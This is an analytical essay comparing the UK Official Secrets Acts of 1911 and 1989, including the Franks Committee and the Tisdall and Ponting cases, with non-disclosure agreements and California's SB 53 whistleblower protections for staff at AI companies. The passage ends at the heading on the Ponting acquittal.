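# Blanket secrecy offences and harm-based disclosure tests: the UK Official Secrets Acts of 1911 and 1989 and confidentiality rules for AI company staff

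## What a confidentiality rule has to decide

A confidentiality rule forbids people from passing on what they learn through their work without permission. Governments write such rules into criminal law, and companies write them into contracts. In 1911 the British Parliament made it a crime for an official to disclose any official information without authority. In 1989 it replaced that offence with narrower ones, most of which require proof that the disclosure did damage or was likely to. Companies that build advanced AI systems rely mainly on contracts, and in September 2025 California enacted a law that limits how far those contracts can stop staff from reporting grave dangers. Britain has tried both a total ban and one that depends on harm, so its experience is a natural place to look for guidance on the AI rules, though the two settings differ in important ways.

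Suppose an employee of an AI company has a document showing that the company cut a safety test short before releasing a model. The employee thinks somebody outside the team should see it and wants to know whom they may tell, such as a senior manager, a lawyer, a government office, an independent researcher or a journalist. The answer differs for each, and depends on the contract, trade secret law, the employee's job and how dangerous the model seems.

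### The five choices

Whoever writes a secrecy rule has to decide whom it binds, what information it covers, what the enforcer must prove about harm, whom a person may lawfully tell, and what the penalty is.

A confidentiality rule can bind only insiders, or it can also bind the people who receive information from them. Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Official Secrets Act 1911* (1911) made it an offence not only to pass on official information but also to receive it with reasonable ground to believe that the communication broke the Act. A rule can also cover anything from a short list of subjects to everything a person learns at work. A blanket rule forbids all unauthorised disclosure, whatever the information and whatever its effect.

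Confidentiality rules can vary most in how they treat harm. A blanket rule requires no proof of harm. Under a damage test, the prosecutor must prove that a disclosure caused, or was likely to cause, a stated kind of harm. The UK's *Official Secrets Act 1989* relies mostly on damage tests. For some intelligence material, it also allows a looser class test, which a prosecutor can meet by showing that disclosing information of that kind would be likely to cause harm, without proving the effect of the particular disclosure. A legislature could also require proof of the speaker's state of mind instead of the consequences. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended this for part of the 1989 Act in its 2020 report, *Protection of Official Data*. Instead of proving damage, prosecutors of Crown servants (ministers, civil servants, soldiers, police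 officers and others who work for the British state) would have to prove a fault element, such as that the defendant knew or believed the disclosure would cause damage.

Very few confidentiality rules forbid all communication, because no organisation could work under such a rule. Rules differ in their lists of protected recipients, meaning the people or bodies to whom the law allows a worker to disclose confidential information without punishment.

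AI companies make these choices in non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid people to share an employer's confidential information. Two public examples show roughly what these agreements contain. The first is the exit agreement that OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, gave departing staff. The company later apologised for some of its terms and promised to drop them from future contracts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The second is the agreement that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, requires every employee to sign. Its terms appear in *X.AI Corp. v. Xuechen Li* (2025), xAI's court complaint against a former engineer.

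| | 1911 Act, section 2 | 1989 Act | AI company NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Officials, government contractors, their employees, people to whom officials entrusted information, and knowing recipients | Crown servants, government contractors and intelligence staff; in narrower circumstances, anyone else who holds the material | The employee who signs, during and after the job |
| What it covers | Anything obtained through the official position | Security and intelligence, defence, international relations, crime and investigation powers | Almost anything confidential about the business, including data, strategies, policies and staffing |
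| Harm to prove | None | Actual or likely damage for most offences; none for intelligence staff | None; xAI employees agree in advance that any breach is an "irreparable injury" |
| Whom one may tell | An authorised person, or someone whom it was a duty "in the interest of the State" to tell | For a Crown servant, only those whom official duty allows | People the work requires or a company officer approves; OpenAI also exempted proceedings before government agencies |
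| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | Damages and a court order; at OpenAI, loss of equity as well |

The two contracts are much closer to the 1911 offence than to the 1989 Act in what they cover and how they treat harm. Their definitions of confidential information are wide enough to include a document about a safety test, and a breach requires no proof of damage. The exemption for government agencies is a real difference, although it may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's wording let a former employee give information to a "claim, hearing or investigation" before a state or federal agency. It is unclear how much that helps someone who wants to prompt an investigation when no agency has opened one.

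### The harm a leak does and the danger it reveals

People use the term "harm threshold" for two different rules, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from treating them as one.

A damage test limits punishment to disclosures that themselves cause harm or are likely to. Under the 1989 Act, for example, a disclosure about defence is damaging if it leads to the death or injury of members of the armed forces or endangers British citizens abroad. If the prosecutor cannot show that the disclosure had such an effect or was likely to, the speaker cannot be convicted on that charge, however improper the disclosure was.

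A danger threshold sets how serious a danger must be before a worker who reports it is protected from retaliation. Here the harm comes from the employer's product or conduct, and the disclosure may help to prevent it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* sets such a threshold for staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the threshold depends on catastrophic risk, which covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Illinois sets a much lower threshold. Its general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI uses as a comparison, protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific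 danger" to employees, public health or safety.

Raising the two thresholds has opposite effects. If Parliament changed "damage" to "serious damage" in the 1989 Act, prosecutors would have to prove more and fewer people would be convicted for speaking. If California raised its threshold from 50 casualties to 500, fewer workers could report a danger safely, and more of them would presumably keep quiet. California has in fact lowered its figure. The draft that the Institute for Law & AI analysed required a risk to more than 100 people, and the final law cut this to 50, which by itself widened the protection. A call for "a high harm threshold" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two is meant.

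Doubt also works in opposite directions. In a prosecution under a damage test, uncertainty about the harm favours the defendant. Under a danger threshold, uncertainty about the danger counts against the worker, who has to have some ground for thinking it grave enough. California softens this by requiring only "reasonable cause to believe", in the statutory text that FindLaw publishes, so the worker need not turn out to be right. But the employee with the document about the safety test has an awkward case even so. The best evidence of how dangerous the model is would have come from the test, and the company stopped the test. What the document proves is that nobody knows, and it is far from obvious that this amounts to reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people could die. (SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the statute itself, which might be the easier route.)

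A document can reveal a serious danger even if disclosing it does little harm. A memo recording that managers ended a test early, for example, might do the company little competitive harm. A file describing exactly how a model helps to make a weapon also reveals a serious danger, but publishing it could do serious harm. Because a damage test covers only the harm and a danger threshold covers only the danger, a court needs something else to weigh one against the other, such as a public interest defence, under which a defendant escapes liability if the disclosure served the public interest. The 1989 Act has no such defence. The Law Commission recommended adding one that would have courts consider the manner of a disclosure as well as its subject, so the defence could still fail for someone who released thousands of irrelevant files along with the one that mattered.

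### Crime, breach of contract and dismissal

The same leak can lead to three kinds of sanction, which differ in who imposes them and what that person has to show.

The state prosecutes crimes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction brings a criminal record and can lead to prison. The 1989 Act adds a political check by requiring the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, for most prosecutions in England and Wales.

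An employer suing for breach of contract has only to show that a breach is more likely than not. It can ask for money or for an injunction, a court order that forbids further disclosure. Anyone who defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. OpenAI's exit agreement sent most disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, and it entitled the company to take back the employee's equity and recover its legal costs if it proved a breach. The "irreparable injury" clause in the xAI agreement is relevant to injunctions because a court will usually grant one only if money could not repair the harm. A judge does not have to accept the clause at face value, but its purpose is plainly to establish harm by prior agreement so that the company does not have to prove it.

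Dismissal is the easiest penalty to impose. In California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, either side may end a job with no fixed term at any time, with or without cause, according to ALFA International's *2024 Labor & Employment Compendium* (2024). The employer does not have to go to court or show harm. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but they generally take effect after the worker has been dismissed and sues, or complains to an agency, for compensation or reinstatement.

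A damage test therefore protects a speaker only against the sanction the legislature has attached it to. An official whose disclosure did no damage may escape conviction under the 1989 Act and still lose the job. The sanctions also overlap for AI staff, because wrongful disclosure of a trade secret in the United States can lead to criminal charges as well as a civil suit. The Institute for Law & AI points out that federal law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

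In California, the employee in the example is generally safest telling a manager with authority over the matter. Telling a lawyer or a government office is reasonably safe if the company seems to have broken a law, since the state's general whistleblower statute, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects reports of violations made internally or to government. If the company has broken no law, that statute does not help, but SB 53 may if the danger looks grave enough and the employee belongs to the small group it covers. Greenberg Traurig describes this group as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. None of these laws protects an employee for going to a journalist.

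### Where the analogy is weak

Any lesson for AI companies from the British Acts is an inference drawn from two separate histories. Parliament wrote the Acts for servants of the state, and the rules for AI staff grew out of American contract, employment and trade secret law.

The most serious difficulty is that English judges have refused to treat governments and private parties alike. *Attorney General v Observer Ltd* (1990), a civil case about confidence, concerned newspaper reports of the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer. The House of Lords held that the Crown must show actual or likely damage to the public interest before a judge will restrain a disclosure. Lord Keith thought that a private person needs to show much less. He gave the example of a donor who wishes to stay anonymous. Publishing the donor's name does the donor no positive harm, but it is enough that the name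 would reach people the donor would rather not tell, whereas the Crown has no private life or feelings to hurt. Lord Keith also agreed with an Australian judgment that a government cannot object to publication merely because it would expose the government's actions to discussion and criticism.

An AI company could fairly rely on this, because part of the British case for a damage test rests on the special position of governments, and the company is a private party with property to protect. But two points weaken its argument. A company whose product might injure thousands of strangers is not much like an anonymous donor. Lord Keith also added that, against a Crown servant, the general public interest in keeping confidences might be damage enough, so even the state had little to prove against its own insiders, and the damage requirement mainly helped the newspapers.

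The penalties also differ. Prison is worse than losing a job or shares, so a legislature has good reason to demand more proof before allowing it. But the engineer in the xAI complaint had sold about $7 million of company stock shortly before leaving, and for someone who still holds that much, a clause that lets the employer take the shares back may deter as strongly as a small chance of prosecution. Another difference is that employees consent to their contracts but not to criminal statutes. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that this counts for much in practice, since very few people seriously consider refusing to sign when they are filling in hiring paperwork.

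The secrets also differ in whom their disclosure harms. A defence leak can get soldiers killed, while the loss of a trade secret mainly hurts its owner and benefits a rival. The xAI suit is a typical use of an NDA. The company alleges that the engineer copied its technology to personal storage and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and that the material could save competitors billions of dollars in research. An employer with a claim like that would have little difficulty meeting a damage test. But commercial and public harm overlap more in AI than in most industries. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or hostile states reproduce it, which is one reason the Institute for Law & AI gives for not protecting every disclosure.

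Finally, the British argument is about democratic government. The Law Commission described a balance between national security and accountable government, and accepted that the state may restrict public servants more tightly than civilians because they owe a duty of "loyalty, reserve and discretion". AI staff owe the state no such duty, and the public does not elect their managers. Companies answer to customers and investors. Competition gives companies a reason for secrecy that a ministry does not have, but customers cannot avoid a danger they have never heard of.

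## Section 2 of the 1911 Act and the ban on all unauthorised disclosure

Britain's first statute on leaks, passed in 1889, punished officials only for giving information to someone who, in the public interest, ought not to have it. Governments found that law hard to enforce, and in 1911 Parliament replaced it with section 2 of the Official Secrets Act, a blanket offence in which the public interest played almost no part. Section 2 lasted until 1989.

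### The 1889 Act

Before 1889 leaking was not a crime in itself. Stevens (1989), in *The Official Secrets Act 1989*, traces the change to Charles Marvin, a temporary clerk at the Foreign Office who also earned money writing for a newspaper, *The Globe*. In 1878 Marvin memorised a secret treaty and gave the paper first the gist and later a full copy, which he wrote out on his own notepaper. The authorities had little except the law of theft to use against him, and the case failed because he had taken neither the document nor any government paper. After further leaks the government drafted a "Breach of Official Trust Bill" in 1888, and Parliament passed it the next year under another name.

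The *Official Secrets Act* of 1889 dealt with spying in its first section and with officials in its second. To convict an official, a prosecutor had to prove that the official had passed on information corruptly or contrary to duty, and that the recipient was someone who ought not to receive it at that time, "in the interest of the State, or otherwise in the public interest". The maximum sentence was a year in prison, or life if the information went to a foreign state. The section covered government contractors only if their contracts obliged them to keep secrets.

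*The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy* (Bartlett and Everett, 2017), a briefing for MPs, reports that critics feared the Bill would punish people who revealed corruption and misconduct in government departments, and that Parliament amended it to add some protection of this kind. Lack of permission alone was therefore not enough for a conviction, though this was not quite a damage test, because the prosecutor did not have to prove any particular harm.

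Prosecutions were rare, and almost all of them, like most of the official complaints, concerned the spying section. Viscount Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, gave examples to the House of Lords in 1911 (*Second Reading*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament). One was a stranger found in the middle of the fortifications at Dover in midwinter, who said he had come to hear the birds sing. To convict such a man, the prosecutor had to prove "a purpose of wrongfully obtaining information", which was seldom possible. Government lawyers also read the Act as requiring the Attorney General's consent even for an arrest, and by the time it arrived the suspect was often far away.

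The section on officials had a different weakness, in that it did not cover newspapers that published what an official had leaked. Governments tried and failed to tighten the law in 1896 and 1908.

### The planning from 1909 and the hour in the Commons

By 1909 many people in Britain believed that German spies were at work in the country. According to the Law Commission's 2017 consultation paper, a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on military matters, recommended a stronger Act. In passages that Stevens quotes from its report, the sub-committee regretted that the government could not prosecute the proprietor of a newspaper that had printed details of warships. It also advised that a Bill "would excite less opposition" if the Secretary of State for War, rather than the Home Secretary, introduced it as a precaution important to national defence.

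The government then waited almost two years. In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, and many people in Britain expected war. The historian Peter Hennessy, whom Bartlett and Everett cite, argues that ministers used the crisis to hurry the Bill through. Haldane introduced the Bill in the Lords on 17 July. The second reading, the debate on a Bill's general principles, consisted of four speeches, all about espionage.

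The Bill had its formal first reading in the Commons on 17 August and went through every remaining stage the next day, according to Hansard's *Official Secrets Bill* (1911). The House met at noon that Friday, during a national railway strike, and dealt with questions and other business first. It was voting on the Bill at the end of the committee stage by 12.45 and passed it soon after one o'clock, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1911). Alpheus Morton, an MP who said he did not want to obstruct the Bill, called the procedure "very unusual". The Attorney General, Sir Rufus Isaacs, answered that there was "nothing novel in the principle of the Bill", as Hansard reports.

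The limited debate concerned police powers and clause 1, the spying clause, which let a court convict someone without proof of any particular prejudicial act. Nobody discussed clause 2. When it came before the committee, the only exchange was a quarrel over clause 1, on which two members thought the chairman had denied them a vote. Clause 2 then passed without a division. The House voted by 107 to 10 to report the Bill without amendment, and the ten included Keir Hardie and Ramsay MacDonald. Colonel Seely, the Under-Secretary for War, assured members that no loyal subject ran "the least risk whatever" of losing any liberty. The Bill became law on 22 August.

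The spy scare explains how quickly the Act was passed much better than it explains what the Act contained. The sub-committee had proposed a new Act two years before the Agadir crisis, and Haldane told the Lords that the Bill followed long deliberation. The complaint about the newspaper shows that officials had wanted the law to cover the press from the beginning.

It is less clear whether ministers deliberately used the Bill's measures against spies to hide section 2. A committee under Lord Franks, which examined the section in 1971 and 1972, concluded from the government's files that ministers "honestly believed" that they were introducing no new principle. This is compatible with the advice about presentation, since a government can choose a convenient moment for a measure it regards as tidying up the law. But ministers were mistaken, because the Bill removed the prosecutor's duty to show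 that a disclosure was against the public interest and made it a crime to receive a leak.

### The parts of the offence

Section 2 begins with a very long list of the people it covered. It applied to anyone who held or had held "office under His Majesty", and the Act defined office to include any employment in or under a government department. It therefore covered a ministry's cleaners as well as its head, and continued to cover them after they retired. Contractors and their employees were now covered even if their contracts did not mention secrecy. The section also applied to anyone whom an official had entrusted with information in confidence, and to anyone holding information obtained in breach of the Act.

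For people who worked for the state, the section covered any information they had obtained through their position. The Franks Committee observed that it "makes no distinction of kind, and no distinctions of degree". It covered partial accounts and the "substance, effect, or description" of a document, so disclosing a document from memory, as Marvin had, gave no protection. Read literally, the section made it a crime for a ministry clerk to tell a friend, without authorisation, what the staff canteen had served for lunch.

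Section 2 made it an offence to communicate the information it covered to anyone other than an authorised person. It was also an offence to keep a document without a right to it, and a 1920 amendment made it an offence to fail to take reasonable care of one. The section did not require harm, and it did not specify a guilty state of mind for the person who disclosed the information.

People who received information had slightly more protection. Even a recipient with reason to suspect a breach could avoid conviction by proving that the communication was "contrary to" their desire. This defence might protect an editor who was sent information unexpectedly, but not a reporter who had asked for it. A reporter who then published the information broke the section a second time. Viscount Burnham told the Lords in 1920 that every national newspaper editor he knew had at some time possessed official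 documents. Even so, governments were slow to use the section against journalists. According to Stevens, the first prosecution of a writer for an article based on an official's leak was in 1963.

The one remaining exception allowed an official to speak to someone whom it was a duty to tell "in the interest of the State". The drafters had adapted this phrase from the 1889 Act, dropping the words "or otherwise in the public interest" and adding the requirement of a duty. Clive Ponting, a civil servant, relied on this exception at his trial in 1985. The 1911 Act also raised the maximum sentence from one year to two.

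The courts applied the section even to disclosures that threatened nobody. In 1926 the retired governor of Pentonville Prison wrote an article for the *Evening News* called "What Bywaters told me", which reported what the murderer Frederick Bywaters had said to him on the eve of his execution. The governor argued that the article had not harmed the public interest, but the court convicted him and fined him £250 with costs. The prosecutor did not have to give any reason why a prison governor should keep a condemned man's confidences, though one can think of some. The authorities took no action against the newspaper's editors.

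### Officials who authorised themselves

Whether a disclosure was an offence under section 2 depended on whether it was authorised, a word the Act did not define. As late as 1986 the Lord Advocate, the government's chief law officer for Scotland, could tell the Lords only that authorisation "depends on the circumstances" (Hansard, 1986). In practice the authority came with the job. Ministers decided what their departments told the public, and because nobody in the department outranked them, a minister who chose to speak was treated as authorised.

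Senior officials had similar latitude. In the Commons debate on the Franks Committee's findings (Hansard, *Official Information (Franks Report)*, 1973), the opposition's spokeswoman said that many senior civil servants "self-authorise", and that outside bodies often found them surprisingly frank. A junior clerk who disclosed the same fact had no such freedom. The spokeswoman thought that Lloyd George's memoirs had broken the Acts in many respects, yet there had never been any question of prosecuting the former prime minister. Newspapers resented this unequal treatment.

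Implied permission could also produce different answers inside one organisation. The Franks Committee heard that the Ministry of Defence had flatly refused to say how many helicopters it was using in an aid operation. The Royal Air Force in Singapore supplied the number through its own information department. A clerk at the ministry in London who gave out the same number would, at least on paper, have committed a crime.

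Section 2 affected most officials more by making them cautious than by bringing them to court. H. W. R. Wade, Professor of English Law at Oxford, told the committee that it was "a classic example of bad law creating bad practice", because it had spread an atmosphere of secrecy that the national interest did not justify. The opposition's spokeswoman, a former Home Office minister, said that the Home Office had told prison officers, welfare officers and prison visitors that they could not give evidence when the legal reform group Justice was studying how prisoners appealed against their convictions.

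### The Attorney General as filter

Section 8 of the 1911 Act forbade any prosecution without the Attorney General's consent, though the police could now arrest a suspect first. This requirement prevented many absurd prosecutions that the wording of section 2 allowed. The Attorney General could consider whether a leak had done any harm, which a jury did not have to consider. In effect, the Attorney General, a member of the government whose secrets had been leaked, applied an informal damage test in private.

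Prosecutions under section 2 were rare. Franks's figures, as Bartlett and Everett report them, show 23 between 1945 and 1971, less than one a year. The conviction figures are less complete. Stevens cites Home Office figures, which he warns are incomplete, of eleven prosecutions from 1945 to 1955, ten of them successful. From 1955 to 1985 the state prosecuted 51 people and one company and obtained 36 convictions. The later series runs well past 1971, so it gives no exact total for the years that Franks studied, but it suggests that defendants whose cases reached court were usually convicted. Defendants over the years included police officers, Post Office workers and a probate clerk who had leaked details of wills before their official release.

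A filter of this kind can keep harmless talk out of court, but people still don't know in advance what they can safely say. In January 1971 a senior minister, William Whitelaw, said that governments should use the Act only where the national interest was genuinely involved, and never to spare ministers embarrassment. The next government could drop that policy without changing the law.

### The Sunday Telegraph trial and the Franks Committee

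When Whitelaw spoke, a case about an embarrassing disclosure was before the courts. The state had charged Jonathan Aitken, a journalist and parliamentary candidate, the editor of the *Sunday Telegraph* and others after the paper published Foreign Office documents about the previous Labour government's policy in the Nigerian civil war. The prosecution failed in 1971. The judge, Mr Justice Caulfield, said that section 2 should be "pensioned off" and that Parliament should replace it with something clearer.

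The acquittals did not settle what the section meant. The opposition's spokeswoman, who herself wanted reform, thought Caulfield's summing-up had given the Act "a rather special interpretation". The trial did show that a prosecution of journalists could fail even when the offence required no proof of harm.

The Home Secretary named the members of the Franks Committee in April 1971 (Hansard, 1971). People often treat the committee as a response to the trial because it followed so soon after. The Home Secretary of 1973 denied this, telling the Commons that his party had promised a review in its 1970 manifesto, after an official report on the civil service had criticised excessive secrecy, and that the trial had only delayed the announcement. The committee included MPs, peers and people from the media, and took evidence from about 114 people and organisations. Its report of September 1972 was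 unanimous, as one of its members, Merlyn Rees, later told the Commons (Hansard, 1976).

Franks called section 2 a "mess". By one calculation, which the Law Commission repeats, a prosecutor could word a charge under it in about 2,000 different ways. The number is so high because a single sentence of the section combines seven kinds of thing that a person might hold with several ways of obtaining it and several things that the person might do with it.

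The Franks committee objected on principle to including an offence that could catch people with no wish to hurt their country in a statute aimed at spies and traitors. It also thought that in a democracy any law restricting information should be much narrower than this one. The committee disliked the section's dependence on the Attorney General as well. Only restraint in prosecuting kept the section from absurdity, but such wide discretion, which an Attorney General could exercise only selectively, caused unease, and people could not tell which disclosures carried a real risk of prosecution.

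### The case for keeping a broad ban

Some experienced people disagreed, or at least doubted that section 2 could be improved on. James Callaghan, Home Secretary until 1970, told the committee that he wanted less restriction but thought it unlikely that any replacement would work better. The Cabinet Office went further and suggested that governments had, in a sense, a right to make secrets for themselves. The Home Secretary's 1973 speech in Hansard sets out the reasons for such views most fully, although by then he was arguing for a wide replacement for the section.

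The advantage of a blanket rule is certainty, because officials need to ask only whether they have permission to disclose something, and do not have to predict the effects. This matters most when the person holding a document cannot see its significance. The Home Secretary pointed out that intelligence work involves assembling many small pieces of information, some of which would not deserve a "secret" label on their own. If each leak is judged separately, every one may seem harmless, even when together they reveal something significant.

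Proving that a leak was damaging is also difficult, because the government may have to explain to the court why the document mattered, and the explanation can be more sensitive than the document. The Home Secretary feared that a trial might add to the damage from a leak, or cause damage when the leak had caused none.

The argument from discipline was that if officials could lawfully release whatever they judged harmless, each would be making disclosure policy, while ministers would still have to answer to Parliament for the results. The last main argument was that secrecy protected candour. Cabinet members speak less freely, and diplomats write blander reports about foreign leaders, if they expect their words to appear in the newspapers. Allies had shared confidential material on the understanding that British criminal law protected it.

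The claim about certainty is weaker than it looks, since officials could not be sure what counted as permission. Discipline does not obviously need the criminal law, because a department can dismiss an official who ignores its instructions. The opposition's spokeswoman answered the warnings about candour and damage by saying that no disaster had followed earlier reforms. Officials had predicted trouble when the government agreed to publish planning inspectors' reports, when the House of Lords narrowed the Crown's right to withhold documents from litigants in 1968, and when the Ombudsman gained access to government papers. These examples are useful evidence of official pessimism, but all three reforms released information through a controlled procedure, unlike a leak.

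The points about assembled fragments and about proof in open court are harder to answer, and neither depends on the employer being a government. An AI company might make both points about the details of a training method or a security system. But they support strict rules only for certain kinds of information, and they don't justify punishing a retired prison governor for an article about a murderer.

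### Limited categories and a minister's certificate

Franks therefore proposed replacing section 2 with a narrower Official Information Act. The criminal law would protect information about defence and internal security, foreign relations, and the currency and reserves, but only where disclosure would be likely to cause serious injury to the security of the nation or the safety of the people. The committee used the government's own security markings to identify such material. A document in these fields would be protected only if it was marked "secret" or above, or "defence-confidential", a new marking for material such as weapons contracts, where the full procedures for secret papers were impractical.

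Four further kinds of information would have protection whatever their marking:

- information that might help someone to commit a crime or escape from prison
- the papers of the Cabinet and its ministerial committees
- information that citizens and companies had given to the government
- official information that somebody used for private gain

Receiving leaked information would no longer be a crime in itself, but passing it on still would be if the person knew, or had reasonable ground to believe, that it came from a breach of the Act.

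The Franks committee proposed a harm threshold but gave the government, rather than the jury, the power to decide whether a case met it. Before a prosecution over classified material, the responsible minister would review the document and certify that its marking had been correct at the time of the leak. The court would have to accept the certificate as conclusive. A defendant could still deny having disclosed the document, or claim to have had authority to disclose it, but could not argue that the disclosure was harmless.

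In 1973 an MP asked whether this made the government "the judge in their own cause". The Home Secretary admitted that the matter was very difficult. He defended the certificate with the argument about secret evidence, and added that ministers, unlike courts, were accountable to Parliament for classification decisions. When another MP asked whether Parliament could actually question a minister about a certificate, he conceded that all governments found it difficult to discuss secret information even in Parliament.

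The government accepted the Franks scheme in principle, subject to changes that the Home Secretary called provisional, almost all of which would have widened it. He wanted the criminal law to cover everything about the security and intelligence services, whatever its marking, and Budget plans and interest rates as well as the currency. He also saw a case for protecting diplomatic reports below the level of "secret", papers that officials prepared for Cabinet discussions, and personal information, however it had reached the government. No Bill followed the debate, and section 2 remained in force for another sixteen years, until Parliament passed the 1989 Act.

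## The Tisdall, Ponting and Spycatcher cases, 1983 to 1988

Labour and Conservative governments each tried to replace section 2 at the end of the 1970s, and each gave up. So the section was still in force when two civil servants leaked papers that embarrassed ministers, Sarah Tisdall in 1983 and Clive Ponting in 1984. Tisdall went to prison, and a jury acquitted Ponting. Meanwhile, the government went to the civil courts to stop the publication of memoirs by Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer. There it had to show harm, which section 2 did not require.

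### The 1978 White Paper and the 1979 Bill

Merlyn Rees, who had sat on the Franks Committee, became Home Secretary in 1976 and announced that November that Labour would replace section 2. His scheme was narrower than the committee's. The criminal law would protect Cabinet papers only if their contents were "secret" or above, and economic information would get no special protection. In a 1988 debate recorded in Hansard's *Protection of Official Information Bill*, Rees said that ministers had decided, without waiting for a new Act, to prosecute only leaks of material classified "secret" or above and to leave the rest to departmental discipline.

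The government published its plans in a 1978 White Paper, a formal statement of proposed legislation, but no Bill reached Parliament. Rees gave two reasons. Most of the colleagues he depended on wanted to add a freedom of information law, which he thought nobody had worked out properly. Labour had also lost its majority and relied on the Liberals, whom he did not trust with the subject. The 1979 election then ended the government's attempt at reform.

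The new Conservative government introduced its own Bill in the Lords later that year. Douglas Hurd, who was Home Secretary by 1988, recalled that two provisions had drawn particular objections. The Bill would have protected all information about security and intelligence, whatever the effect of disclosing it. It would also have left a minister to certify whether a leak about defence or foreign relations was likely to cause serious injury to the nation. Franks had proposed this certificate, and the Conservatives had objected to it when they were in opposition. The government withdrew the Bill after newspapers attacked it and critics argued that it would have prevented full discussion of Anthony Blunt, the art historian whose past as a Soviet spy had just become public.

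Critics of section 2 had wanted a harm threshold for years, but they rejected one that the government could apply in its own favour. The government then dropped the subject, and in April 1984 the Attorney General, Sir Michael Havers, told the Commons that the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, did not intend to introduce further legislation (Hansard 1984).

### Sarah Tisdall and the cruise missiles

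Tisdall was a junior clerk in the Foreign Secretary's private office. In October 1983 she anonymously delivered copies of two documents by Michael Heseltine, the Defence Secretary, to *The Guardian*. They gave the expected arrival date of American nuclear cruise missiles at the Greenham Common air base and his plan for handling the announcement. Tisdall later said that Heseltine planned to leave the Commons for a press conference at the base before the Opposition could question him in detail. According to Bartlett and Everett, this was her specific reason for the leak, though she was also unhappy with government policy in general.

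*The Guardian* printed the secret minute in full on 31 October, so the government knew the newspaper had the document or a copy. Thatcher at first decided against legal proceedings. The index to her office's papers on the case, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *PREM19/1381* (2018), shows that Heseltine then urged the government to try to recover the document so that investigators could identify the source. The newspaper refused to return it with the identifying details intact. By then Thatcher was willing to go to court, but she opposed jailing journalists if they defied a court order.

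The Contempt of Court Act 1981 protected journalists' sources, with exceptions for the interests of justice, national security and the prevention of disorder or crime. *The Guardian* relied on this protection because markings on the copy might reveal who had sent it. The High Court ruled for the government in December, and the newspaper had to hand over the copy after the Court of Appeal agreed on 16 December. The House of Lords upheld the order in October 1984, after Tisdall's sentence had ended.

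The copy led investigators to Tisdall, who admitted the leak to the police and pleaded guilty under section 2. In March 1984 Mr Justice Cantley sentenced her to six months in prison. He said that people who leaked secret material would not escape prison by claiming, even honestly, that they thought it would do no harm. The government did not prosecute the journalists. Havers explained in a written answer (Hansard, 1984) that they had committed no comparable breach of trust, and that the evidence against them had been obtained through a civil court order.

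The court received an assessment of the damage, although the offence did not require proof of damage. Havers told MPs that, according to the assessment, disclosing the delivery plans could have encouraged opponents of the missiles to obstruct the convoys, risking violence between demonstrators and security forces. It could also have embarrassed Britain with allies it had consulted about the timetable. Havers conceded that the expected damage "did not occur", because the Ministry of Defence had quickly changed its plans.

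Under a damage test, Tisdall's guilt would have been open to argument. The prosecution could have said that disorder was likely when she delivered the papers, and that the ministry's quick reaction did not make the leak harmless. The defence could have replied that the only proven result was a change of schedule. A test that covers likely as well as actual harm would probably have made disclosing the timetable an offence. Tisdall had objected to the plan for avoiding questions in Parliament, but every harm Havers listed came from the timetable. If she had copied only the passages about Parliament, she would still have been guilty under section 2.

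In December 1983 Ian Willmore, a trainee at the Department of Employment, gave the magazine *Time Out* a memorandum about advice that the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, had given the department on industrial relations law. Havers decided not to prosecute him, saying that governments should use section 2 sparingly. He counted 14 prosecutions between 1979 and April 1984.

### Clive Ponting and the sinking of the Belgrano

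A British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in May 1982, during the Falklands War. In July 1984, Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, sent two documents about the sinking to Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP. According to The Justice Gap, an online legal magazine, the documents showed that the ship had been sailing away from the British task force, which contradicted Thatcher's account.

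The ministry brought the case to the Director of Public Prosecutions on 13 August, and Havers approved a prosecution by telephone four days later, while on holiday. He told the Commons that he had consulted no minister outside his own office (Hansard (1985)). The opposition's legal spokesman understood that the head of the ministry's police had recommended against prosecuting. When other MPs asked whether officials had promised Ponting immunity if he resigned, Havers answered that neither he nor the Defence Secretary knew of any such offer.

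MPs on both sides accepted that Ponting had not endangered national security. Havers replied that section 2 did not exist only to protect security, and that Ponting's seniority made his breach of trust worse. The trial was an unusually clear test of a blanket rule because Ponting admitted sending the documents and the case against him did not depend on any harm.

Ponting's defence relied on the exception in section 2 that let a person share information with someone they had a duty to tell "in the interest of the State". He argued that an MP was such a person when ministers were misleading Parliament, and that the interests of the state could differ from those of the government in office.

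The judge, Mr Justice McCowan, rejected this reading. According to Irish Legal News' *Clive Ponting's timely legal legacy*, he had to be dissuaded halfway through the trial from stopping it and directing a conviction. In his summing-up he said that "duty" meant the official duty of Ponting's post. He told the jurors that the interests of the state were its policies as they stood in July 1984, whatever Ponting, Dalyell or the jurors thought those policies should have been, and that an honest belief to the contrary was no defence. In practice, this meant the policies of the government of the day. The Spectator's *Houdini Ponting* put the odds against an acquittal at 50 to 1 or longer after these directions. The jury acquitted Ponting on 11 February 1985.

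The trial also showed how a prosecution can spread secrets further. The defence asked for a highly classified document, nicknamed the "crown jewels", which the prosecution had not intended to use. Havers thought an edited version would mislead the jury, so he obtained permission to show them all of it. The jurors, whom the authorities had vetted, therefore read a document that the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was still asking to see.

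### What the acquittal decided

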